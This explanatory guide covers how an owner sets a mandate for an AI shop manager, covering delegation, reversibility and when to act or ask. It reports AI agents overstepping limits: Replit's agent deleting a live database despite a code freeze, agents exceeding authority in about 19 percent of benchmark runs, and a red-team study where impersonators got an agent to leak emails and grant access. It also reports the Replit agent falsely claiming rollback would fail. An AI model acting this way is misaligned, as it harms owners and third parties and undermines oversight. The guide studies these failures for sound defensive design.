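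Actions that are each allowed can still add up to something the owner never authorised. If the manager could place orders of up to £2,500, it could replace the £24,000 contract with twelve monthly orders of £2,000. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a test for the whole sequence, which can cover running totals, the order of the steps and who takes them. In their example, a company lets an employee draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted themselves.

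Making a test in the mandate stricter can never let in an action that was previously outside the envelope, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the manager also gets a new tool or role. The owner should therefore reread the mandate whenever the manager gains one. Stability measures how much of the envelope stays the same when someone rewords the mandate without meaning to change it. Suppose "regular customers" and "loyal customers" each admit 40 refunds from last year's list, but only 30 refunds are admitted by both. The two versions disagree about 20 of the 50 refunds that either would allow, so the stability is 1 − 20/50, or 0.6. An owner who gets a number like that should replace the adjective with a figure, such as five orders in the past year.

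Armesto and Kolb propose all this but haven't tested it in a working system. The four questions are still a good checklist, because they separate a refund the manager doesn't understand from one it isn't allowed to pay.

### Why one approval covers one action

An owner who agrees to a refund has approved only that refund. Armesto and Kolb define an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time, and changing any of these can turn it into an action that needs its own permission. Each time the owner waived the refund policy, they did so for one customer and based on the facts they knew then, so no earlier waiver gives the manager permission to pay the next customer.

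The law can be more generous to human agents. In *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1968), a company's chairman had repeatedly committed it to contracts on his own and told the board afterwards, and the board had accepted this. The English Court of Appeal held that the board's conduct gave him implied actual authority to make another such commitment. An owner who accepts out-of-policy refunds every Monday without comment is behaving rather like that board. It is better for the owner to write "this one only" or a proper rule, such as "refund regular customers up to £60 outside the policy until 31 March".

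The owner can approve several actions at once by approving a plan. For example, if the owner agrees to a plan for replacing a damaged order that includes a courier and a partial refund, the manager can take each of those steps without asking again. It can't use the same approval to send a courier for somebody else's order.

### Whose instructions count

A mandate must also identify the owner in a way the manager can check. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could talk to it too. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

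The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless it looked obviously harmful. One researcher invented an urgent deadline and got an agent called Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. Ash then supplied the text of nine unrelated ones. Another non-owner asked Ash to delete an email that contained a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup. This left the email in the mailbox, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the setup.

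Impersonating the owner worked too, but only in a new conversation. When a researcher adopted the owner's display name in a channel where Ash already knew them, Ash compared the permanent account numbers and refused. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, took a new name and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account number into the agent's instructions, which solves the problem on only one platform. The shop's owner could also make the mandate read-only and allow changes only through one verified account.

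A person with a genuine grievance can be just as hard for an agent to handle. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them, and one of them rejected every apology and demanded more. Ash deleted names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. Ash's owner then told it that the server belonged to Ash, and it stayed. A customer with a valid complaint may deserve an apology and a refund, but the complaint doesn't entitle the customer to give the manager orders.

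The study shows that an agent can have a clearly designated owner and still obey whoever is talking to it. It was a search for weaknesses, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

### Passing authority to worker agents

In Friday's mandate, only the entry on delivery firms lets the manager delegate. If the owner also allowed it for provisional refunds, the manager could let the customer-messages agent pay up to £100 of the £150, but not £200, because nobody can delegate more authority than they have. Askell and Carlsmith apply the same principle to products built on Claude, where a business can't give its users more trust than it has itself. The shares must also total no more than £150, since three workers with £100 each could spend £300 without any of them exceeding its limit.

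When Claude directs other copies of Claude, Askell and Carlsmith want the copies to treat it as they would a business or user giving them a task. The directing Claude should treat whatever they return as information, even if it contains instructions. If the dispatch agent reports that the other firm is cheaper and adds "cancel today's booking", the manager should consider the price and decide for itself whether to cancel. If a worker reports that the owner has approved something, the manager should look for the approval.

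Chains of agents also complicate the law, especially when different companies built the agents. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a law student, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent and that many systems already use more than one.

The second phase of Project Vend tested an AI manager. In the first phase, the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, had given too many discounts and free items. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs therefore gave it a manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items by half.

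But Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the whole sale each time. Anthropic suspects the shop began to make money despite Cash's management. Other changes in the same period included better models and tools, so the figures can't isolate what Cash contributed.

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered a member of staff $10 an hour to guard the shop, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. An owner who wants a second opinion on such commitments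 will get less from another copy of the same model than from a person or a fixed rule. Forcing Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them was among the changes that helped most.

### When every worker stays within its task

Workers can respect all their limits and still produce a bad result together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000.

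The program couldn't meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would already have averaged $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and 5 or less for two older or smaller models. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17, so an owner can't infer from one task how a team will do on another.

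Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team these three behaviours explained.

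| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

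The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change anyone's files. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each programmer more cautious. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help.

Nor did requiring programmers to escalate any safety concern to the project manager, which is probably the first rule most owners would think of. A likely reason is that a programmer who never runs the complete program has no concern to report. In the shop, the product-page agent might promise delivery by Monday while the dispatch agent books a firm that delivers on Tuesday, even though each has done its job. The manager needs to check the whole order itself or give one worker the task and the authority to fix what it finds.

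The evidence is limited to versions of Claude. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, and the lead and the specification together closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6. The study also treats the single agent's compromise between safety and cost as the right one, although an owner might have chosen differently.

### How often agents exceed their authority

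A written mandate is only useful if the agent keeps to it. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user hadn't authorised, and expanded them into 286 test tasks in areas such as shopping, finance and office work. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completion and a list of actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account.

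The software didn't block the forbidden actions, and the agents could finish every task without them. Four models attempted each task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents could ask a simulated user questions, and the user answered without volunteering what the limits were. Another model judged the results, and a human who checked 100 runs agreed with 97 percent of its verdicts on authority.

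Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6 percent for the worst. Completing the job did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority, since 19.1 percent of completed runs also included an unauthorised action. The table compares the rates under different conditions.

| Condition | Rate | Compared with | Rate |
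|---|---|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% | High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Unauthorised action does direct harm | 17.9% | It does no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious text tries to mislead the agent | 17.6% | Ordinary pressure | 23.5% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent didn't ask | 21.6% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. The third row is more worrying for an honest owner with ordinary customers, because ordinary pressure led agents to do the wrong thing more often than deliberate attacks did. That pressure could come from an old note in the agent's memory, a message from a colleague or something that happened during the task.

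These rates don't carry over directly to everyday work. Every task was based on a case in which an agent had overstepped, or on a variation of one, so the tasks were probably harder than average. On the other hand, the judge checked only for the listed actions and would have missed any others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit.

Agents asked the user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. Those runs had a lower rate of unauthorised actions, even after Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences in model, framework, effort and subject. Asking may have prevented some violations, or the agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The simulated user was always available, so the agents never had to choose between exceeding their authority and waiting for a reply.

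## Judging whether an action can be undone

When an agent oversteps its mandate, or makes a bad choice within it, the damage depends partly on whether anyone can correct the mistake. An action is *reversible* if someone can undo its effects with acceptable expense and effort, and can still do so when the owner is due to review it.

Almost any action can be undone with enough effort or money, so the manager should consider how hard that would be and how long it will remain possible. Restoring a product page takes a minute, but the shop can recover a £50 refund only if the customer agrees. If the manager can cancel a courier until 08:00 on Saturday, the booking is reversible on Friday night but not when the owner returns on Monday. The manager also shouldn't call an action reversible just because the loss falls on other people. If the shop sends out the wrong parcel, it can send the right one,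 but the customer has to wait in for the courier twice.

Safin and Balta also classify actions by how hard each one is to undo in practice. They put drafts, pending records and editable fields at one level, and payments, final submissions and changes to official records at a higher one, where a reversal may require a formal appeal.

### Severity, detection and authority

Severity is how much harm an action does if nobody undoes it. Throwing away a cardboard box is irreversible but trivial, while setting every price in the shop to £1 is easy to undo but could quickly ruin the business. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a single scale that combines severity and reversibility, from 0 for a reversible action confined to the user's own workspace to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The scale works for ranking incidents, but it has no obvious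 place for a reversible action that could do severe harm, such as the £1 prices.

Being able to undo an action is also useless if nobody notices the mistake in time. Correcting the sales tax on one invoice is simple, but nobody may check until the accounts are due, when there may be a year of invoices to correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists consequence, reversibility and verifiability as separate criteria for how much autonomy to give AI in software security, along with urgency and exposure to attack.

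An action can be reversible and still be outside the manager's authority. The manager could raise a price on Saturday and lower it on Sunday, but Friday's mandate rules out price changes. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that finds a company overspending on software subscriptions. The company would probably want a person to approve any cancellations, even though it could usually subscribe again.

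### Six hard cases

**A sent email.** Safin and Balta count email as reversible in one public office, where an agent sends incoming documents to the responsible department and the people there can correct its mistakes. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* groups email with publishing grades and requires a person to approve the exact message. The two sources are probably about different kinds of email. A colleague can redirect a misdirected document in a minute. If the manager emails a customer to promise a free replacement, a second email can withdraw the promise, but the customer may still hold the shop to it.

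If the manager posts a customer list publicly and removes it five minutes later, it can't recall copies that others have made. It can limit some of the damage by changing a leaked password, but nobody can change a customer's date of birth. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check reviews the agent's commands, and Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets or private code to outside destinations. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the check blocked the attempt.

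**Deleting a backed-up file** is reversible only if the backup is recent, complete and accessible. A copy made at 02:00 lacks everything the shop has recorded since. Programmers face the same problem with a command that resets a project to its last saved version. The command erases any work they haven't saved, so auto mode checks the state of the project first.

Correcting a public price does not undo the orders customers have already placed at the wrong one. Suppose the manager lists a £40 lamp at £4 and corrects the price an hour later. If ten customers have ordered by then, the shop must either lose £360 or cancel ten orders and apologise.

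Steps that could each be reversed on their own can be hard to undo together. Suppose the manager reserves stock with a new supplier, tells the old one to skip next month's delivery, and rewrites the product pages to match the new goods. Within days, the old supplier may have sold its stock elsewhere, leaving the owner little choice but to sign with the new one. The manager should therefore consider what it would take to reverse all the steps, not just each one.

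A choice becomes harder to undo as later work builds on it, even if nobody makes another decision about it. For example, a new format for product codes takes ten minutes to change on Friday night. By Monday, the dispatch agent has printed 300 labels with it and a delivery firm has loaded the codes into its own system.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit that builds software from users' descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes to the live system. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work.

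That was false. Lemkin recovered the data, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his posts saying that the rollback had worked. A Replit spokesperson later said in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had hallucinated the claim, and that the company now makes it search Replit's documentation for the answer. An owner who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand, or waited until it could no longer be restored. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim, knowing what agents are like.

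An agent can also wrongly assume that an action can be undone. Replit now explains in its documentation that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but restoring live data takes a separate procedure. An agent that knew only that a rollback function existed might delete live data, believing that one click would restore it.

The deletion was unauthorised even though the data was recovered, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. According to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*, changes now go to the development copy, and a developer has to move them into the live one. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the most important change because, as the UT Austin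 lecture points out, the freeze was only a written instruction that the model could ignore, and the model still had access to the live database.

### Checking that an undo works

Before relying on an undo, the manager can take four steps:

1. List the action's effects, including those on other people.
2. Find out who can undo each one.
3. Test the undo on something unimportant.
4. Find the time after which it fails, and compare that with the owner's return.

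The table applies them to booking one of the shop's two usual delivery firms for Saturday.

| Effect | Who can undo it | Test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm reserves a van | The manager, on the firm's website | Book and cancel a slot for next week | Saturday, 08:00 |
| The other firm gives away the slot the shop usually takes | The other firm, if it still has room | Ask how long it holds a slot | When another customer takes it |
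| Customers receive a delivery date | Nobody, though the manager can send a correction | None | When customers make plans around it |
| The firm receives the customers' addresses | Only the firm can delete them | None | No reliable undo |

Every deadline falls before Monday, so the owner will have no chance to reverse the choice. That is acceptable because the owner has delegated the decision and little depends on it. The last effect hardly matters either, since the firm already handles addresses for the shop, though it would matter more with an unfamiliar firm.

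Before deleting the customer records, the manager could restore ten of them from the backup into a separate copy and compare them with the originals. If the test fails, the manager still has the records and knows that deleting them would be irreversible.

### Making actions easier to undo

When an action has no undo, the manager can often create one. Safin and Balta recommend *write staging*, in which the agent writes to a draft or pending record and the real one changes only when someone commits the draft. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent files reports of completed jobs and might overwrite a good record. The consultant CJ Combs added a second agent, which puts new records in temporary storage and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests leaving critical jobs, such as deleting dormant accounts, to a fixed script that also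 saves an "undo file" describing the original state.

Staging copies let an agent experiment. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026), a tool from Columbia University, lets an agent save a snapshot of its working environment, try one fix, restore the snapshot and try another. The database company Neon provides restore points that capture an app's code and data together, so nobody restores one without the other. These tools can only restore what they have saved, so if the first fix sent 200 emails, restoring the snapshot won't recall them.

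For messages and payments, the manager has to delay the irreversible part. It can schedule an email to go out an hour later, or queue a payment for a person to release. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends queuing for agents that handle payments, with a block of instructions telling Claude never to send money itself. A business that wants its agent to send payments should leave out that instruction and have a person approve each one. This is stricter than Friday's mandate, which lets the manager pay a £50 refund on a provisional answer. Under Anthropic's advice, the customer would wait until Monday.

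A cancellation clause can make a contract easier to undo. Signing the £24,000 supplier contract without asking was worth £1,000 on average. Suppose the supplier lets the shop cancel until Wednesday for a £150 fee. The owner can then review the contract on Monday and cancel if it is a bad one. Signing is now worth £1,740 on average, which is a 60 percent chance of gaining £3,000 less a 40 percent chance of paying £150. That is close to the £1,800 from asking an owner who never errs. The manager still isn't allowed to sign, but it can ask the supplier for the clause or for an offer that stays open until Monday evening.

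### What it is worth to wait until Monday

If the manager leaves the customer records alone, the owner can still delete them later. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), analysed it for decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. Someone who preserves the land can still build on it next year, but can't get the natural area back after building. If better information is coming, comparing today's average gains and losses overstates the value of building, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

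Suppose the shop has no backup of the records and storing them costs £200 a year. There is a 5 percent chance that the shop will need them, in which case not having them would cost £10,000. The owner can tell on Monday whether the shop needs them. The table shows the average cost of each choice, depending on how long the shop would have to store the records to be safe.

| Choice | One year | Ten years |
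|---|---|---|
| Delete now | £500 | £500 |
| Keep for the whole period | £200 | £2,000 |
| Wait, then do what the owner decides | £11 | £101 |

Storage for the 63 hours costs £1.44. After that, there is a 95 percent chance that the owner deletes the records at no further cost and a 5 percent chance that the shop pays to keep them, which adds £10 or £100 on average. Waiting is the cheapest choice in both columns, but whether deleting is cheaper than keeping depends on the column.

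In the ten-year column, deleting beats keeping by £1,500 on today's information, but waiting until Monday for the owner's answer reduces the average cost by about £400. Waiting would be worthwhile even if there were only a 1 percent chance that the owner could settle the matter, since 1 percent of £400 is £4 and waiting costs £1.44. A manager could miss this if it assumes that it will know no more on Monday, because the £1.44 then looks wasted on records it is going to delete anyway.

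But waiting too long can cause problems. If nobody ever answers, the shop keeps the records indefinitely, and data-protection law may require it to delete personal data it no longer needs. Waiting can also remove an option, as with the supplier's offer, which will have lapsed by Monday.

### Sorting actions into tiers

No manager can work through all this for every action, so several organisations recommend default rules for broad types of action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of Amazon's advice to its cloud customers, has three tiers. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, keeps the operator informed about medium-risk ones, and needs approval for anything high-risk or irreversible. The UT Austin lecture has five tiers, shown here with examples from the shop.

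| Tier | Default control | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Read last year's orders |
| Reversible, in the agent's own workspace | Automatic, with a record of changes | Draft new product wording |
| Reversible, in a shared space | Notify someone | Put a draft contract in the owner's folder |
| Consequential, outside the organisation | A person approves the exact action | Sign the supplier contract |
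| Irreversible or destructive | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure | Delete customer records |

Tiers are quick to apply but crude. The lecture's fourth tier includes email, so a shop that followed it strictly would leave every customer without a reply for 63 hours. A sample prompt from Anthropic has a similar drawback because it requires the agent to ask before sending messages or doing anything else that other people can see. Owners can avoid this by using the tiers only for actions the mandate doesn't mention.

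### The dispute over "proceed without asking"

Claude Code users disagree about whether an agent should go ahead with an action if it is reversible and nobody has forbidden it. They have argued over this since one of them, Milco, complained in *Proceed Without Asking* that Claude Code kept doing things nobody had asked for. Milco found a paragraph in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's own. According to this paragraph, the user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task. It instructs the model, "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The model should stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope, according to the same instructions.

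The paragraph is genuine. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, the Korean edition of a public guide for developers, includes the same words in English. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has an earlier version for "autonomous pipelines", where no one is present, and pairs it with an instruction to pause before destructive or irreversible actions. It is less clear who receives the paragraph in Claude Code. Milco found it twice in the program file and concluded that the software adds it only under certain settings. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompt (Willison, 2026).

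Milco was at the keyboard, so the premise was false. Milco's own instructions to the agent now cancel the paragraph and add that "Reversibility confers no mandate." They require the agent to ask about every technical decision that has more than one defensible answer.

Earlier prompts were closer to Milco's view. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) records a rule against committing changes (saving them to the project's history) unless the user explicitly asks. Programmers can easily undo a commit, so the rule must have been about permission. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, on ironblue.pages.dev, reproduces another version, where the reasoning is that pausing to confirm does little harm compared with lost work or unintended messages, and that approval covers only the scope the user specified.

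Milco is right about the principle, though the disputed sentence doesn't quite contradict it. The sentence covers only reversible actions "that follow from the original request", so the authority is supposed to come from the request. But the agent decides what follows from the request, and telling it that nobody can answer makes it more likely to guess. Anthropic's guide attributes much of the paragraph's effect to the statement that the user isn't watching, and warns that the agent may ask fewer questions about ambiguous requests. The UT Austin lecture has a rule against treating an operator's absence as implied permission.

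Undoing changes also takes the user's time. If an agent makes 20 unwanted but reversible changes, the user has to find, understand and undo all 20, which may take longer than answering a question would have.

But Milco's replacement would work badly in the shop, because many choices about product wording have more than one defensible answer and the manager would hold them all until Monday. According to the guide, stopping to ask suits people who work alongside the agent, and developers who want particular checks can list them straight after the statement about the user's absence. The shop's owner could add the paragraph on Friday evening, list signing contracts and deleting records as reasons to stop, and remove it on Monday morning, when the statement about the owner's absence would no longer be true.

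## Calculating when to act and when to ask

Friday's mandate lets the manager pay a £50 refund provisionally if the owner's past decisions suggest the owner would approve, but it doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. The manager might put the chance of approval at 70 percent, 85 percent or 98 percent, so it needs a threshold above which it can pay without asking.

### The escalation threshold

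Suppose asking costs £5, which covers the owner's time and any harm from waiting for a reply, and paying a refund that the owner would have refused costs £50. If p is the probability that paying is right, then paying costs (1 − p) × £50 on average. The manager should ask when this is more than £5, which happens when p is below 0.9. In general, an agent should ask when

p < 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

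The right-hand side is the *escalation threshold*.

| Chance that paying is right | Average cost of paying | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | £15.00 | £5 | Ask |
| 85% | £7.50 | £5 | Ask |
| 90% | £5.00 | £5 | Either |
| 98% | £1.00 | £5 | Pay |

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold alone minimises the average cost, provided the agent's probabilities are accurate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of asking. It is 50 percent when an error costs twice as much as asking, and 99 percent when an error costs a hundred times as much.

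If an error costs less than asking, the manager should never ask. This applies to the product wording, which the owner can correct in a minute on Monday. A bad supplier contract would lose £2,000, so the manager would need to be 99.75 percent sure to sign one without asking. Deleting customer records that the shop turns out to need would cost £10,000, which raises the threshold to 99.95 percent. But the mandate reserves both decisions for the owner, so the manager may not make them however sure it is.

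The formula assumes that whoever answers is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption for a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one. If the stronger model is right with probability q, q replaces the 1 in the formula. An adviser who is right 95 percent of the time would lower the refund threshold from 90 to 85 percent.

Shaikh's agent can also keep working and see whether the evidence becomes clearer. While it can still learn something with little effort, it should ask less readily than the simple formula suggests. For example, the manager could spend a few seconds reading last year's refund decisions and might then not need to ask.

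### What overconfidence costs

An agent is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, when it is 90 percent sure, it is right about 90 percent of the time. Suppose the manager is overconfident by 10 percentage points. It believes a refund has a 92 percent chance of being right when the true figure is 82 percent, so it pays the refund without asking. That costs £9 on average, while asking would have cost £5. In effect, its threshold for acting without asking has dropped from 90 to 80 percent.

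The table shows the result over many refunds if the true chances are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent.

| Manager's confidence | Refunds it asks about | Refunds it wrongly pays | Average cost per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 1% | £4.50 |
| 10 points too high | 60% | 4% | £5.00 |
| 10 points too low | 100% | 0% | £5.00 |
| 20 points too high | 40% | 9% | £6.50 |

A manager whose confidence is 10 points too high makes four times as many wrong payments as one whose confidence is accurate. The owner might still prefer it at first, because it asks fewer questions and the wrong payments take longer to notice. If its confidence is 20 points too high, the owner would do better with a manager that asked about every refund.

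The owner can check calibration by having the manager write down its confidence before each decision. If it was about 95 percent sure of 50 refunds and the owner would have refused eight of them, it was right 84 percent of the time. It should then treat 95 percent confidence as closer to 84, although 50 cases give only a rough estimate. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If the owner approves 80 percent of these refunds, a manager that assigns 80 percent confidence to each one is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell good refunds from bad ones and will ask about them all.

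Shaikh proves that an agent's miscalibration sets an upper bound on how far its costs can exceed the lowest achievable, and concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for when to hand over a decision. The agent has to learn its calibration from past cases with known outcomes. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. A shop with a few unusual refunds a month would collect those cases slowly.

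### From unreadable characters to learning to defer

The threshold is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1957 and 1970 for machines that read printed characters. Chow gave the machine a *reject option*, which let it reject a character when its best guess was too likely to be wrong. The best threshold depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error, as in the refund example.

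In his 1999 work on mixed-initiative systems, Eric Horvitz applied similar reasoning to a program that read a user's email and could add meetings to a calendar. The program could act, ask the user or do nothing, so it needed two thresholds. It did nothing if the user probably didn't want a meeting, asked if it was unsure, and acted if it was confident enough that the user wanted one. An AI manager can often do nothing too, which may be better than acting or asking.

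Chow's machine accounted only for its own chance of error. In *learning to defer*, which researchers developed from about 2018, a system also learns which cases a human expert handles better and sends those to the expert. For example, a manager might be only 70 percent sure that a photo of a broken lamp is genuine, but asking the owner won't help unless the owner is better at spotting fakes.

### Only questions that could change the action

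A question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change what the manager does. Suppose a lamp arrives broken and the manager doesn't know whether the damage happened in the warehouse or in the van. If the customer gets a refund either way, the manager can issue it without finding out.

Decision theorists made this idea precise in the 1960s as the *value of information*. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. For each question, the agent lists the possible answers, works out the best action after each one, and averages the results according to how likely the answers are. It then subtracts the value of the best action it could take now:

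value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

In the delivery firm example, suppose the owner is still answering messages on Friday evening. There is a 30 percent chance that a large trade order has to go out on Saturday, and only the owner knows whether it does. If so, the punctual firm is £40 better for the shop; otherwise, the cheap firm is £10 better. Booking the cheap firm therefore loses £12 on average (30 percent of £40), and booking the punctual one loses £7 (70 percent of £10).

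If the manager doesn't ask, it should book the punctual firm, even though that is probably the wrong one. Asking costs £5 and removes an average loss of £7, so the manager should ask. If the chance of a trade order were only 10 percent, the manager should book the cheap firm without asking, because the average loss of £4 would be less than the cost of asking.

The escalation threshold is a special case of this calculation. When every error costs the same and the owner's answer resolves the uncertainty, asking is worth (1 − p) times the cost of an error. The delivery example needs the longer calculation because its two possible errors have different costs.

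Dong and colleagues compared this method with asking a fixed number of questions and with using hand-tuned confidence thresholds. In one test, the agent earned 1 point for identifying an animal or 10 for identifying a patient's disease. The value of information rises with the stakes, but a single confidence threshold treats both cases alike. With 0.01 points deducted per question, their method scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49. Across this test and two others, on choosing flights and shopping online, their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the agent gets its probabilities from a language model, so it will undervalue questions if that model is overconfident.

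The value of asking also depends on how easily the user can correct a mistake afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe an agent that takes into account that the user may correct it. The agent considers several things the user might mean, simulates both the user's answer to a question and the user's correction of a finished attempt, and compares the two. When corrections were easy, the agent often calculated that it would gain nothing by asking first. In the shop, that would favour showing the owner new product wording over asking what the owner would like. This works only if the owner reads the wording and notices what is wrong.

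In a household planning task where the user couldn't correct the agent afterwards, the method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the simulated user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often when set to reason harder. An owner who pays for more reasoning may therefore get a manager that is more likely to rely on its own interpretation.

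### The thresholds that models already have

A model that nobody has given a threshold still behaves as if it had one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured it using five sets of recorded human decisions:

- whether guests kept or cancelled a hotel booking
- whether a lender approved a loan
- whether people judged a Wikipedia comment to be toxic
- which of two films a viewer rated higher
- whom an autonomous car should save in an unavoidable accident

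The last set served only as a check, since agents rarely face such dilemmas. The models tested on it passed 68 to 100 percent of the cases to a human.

In each trial, a model first predicted what the human had decided. Most trials included a hint about accuracy, such as a statement that a simple rule based on credit scores correctly predicts 91 percent of similar loan decisions. The model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hint to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time.

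| Family | Model and implicit threshold | Model and implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91% | mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% | Small 24B: 85% |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were always right. GPT-5-nano's threshold happens to be close to the 90 percent that suits the £50 refund, but GPT-5-mini, from the same family, would pay many refunds it should ask about. Neither family nor size predicts the threshold, so an owner has to measure it for each model.

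DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the trials without a hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did when told that the accuracy was 90 percent, they took 90 percent as its estimate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent. Because the measure relies on behaviour, it may also reflect other reasons for escalating.

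Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to the true 78 percent, but it was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. An AI manager like that could look well calibrated overall and still badly misjudge its accuracy on refunds.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two models' behaviour. They assumed that an error was four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act alone only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. They then counted how often each model made the better choice by that standard.

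| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Model also told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Model also reasons for longer | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

In the second row, Qwen had both numbers it needed and still did hardly better than before. Shaikh's advice to put calibration first suits a program that follows the threshold exactly, but a model left to decide for itself may have good information and not use it.

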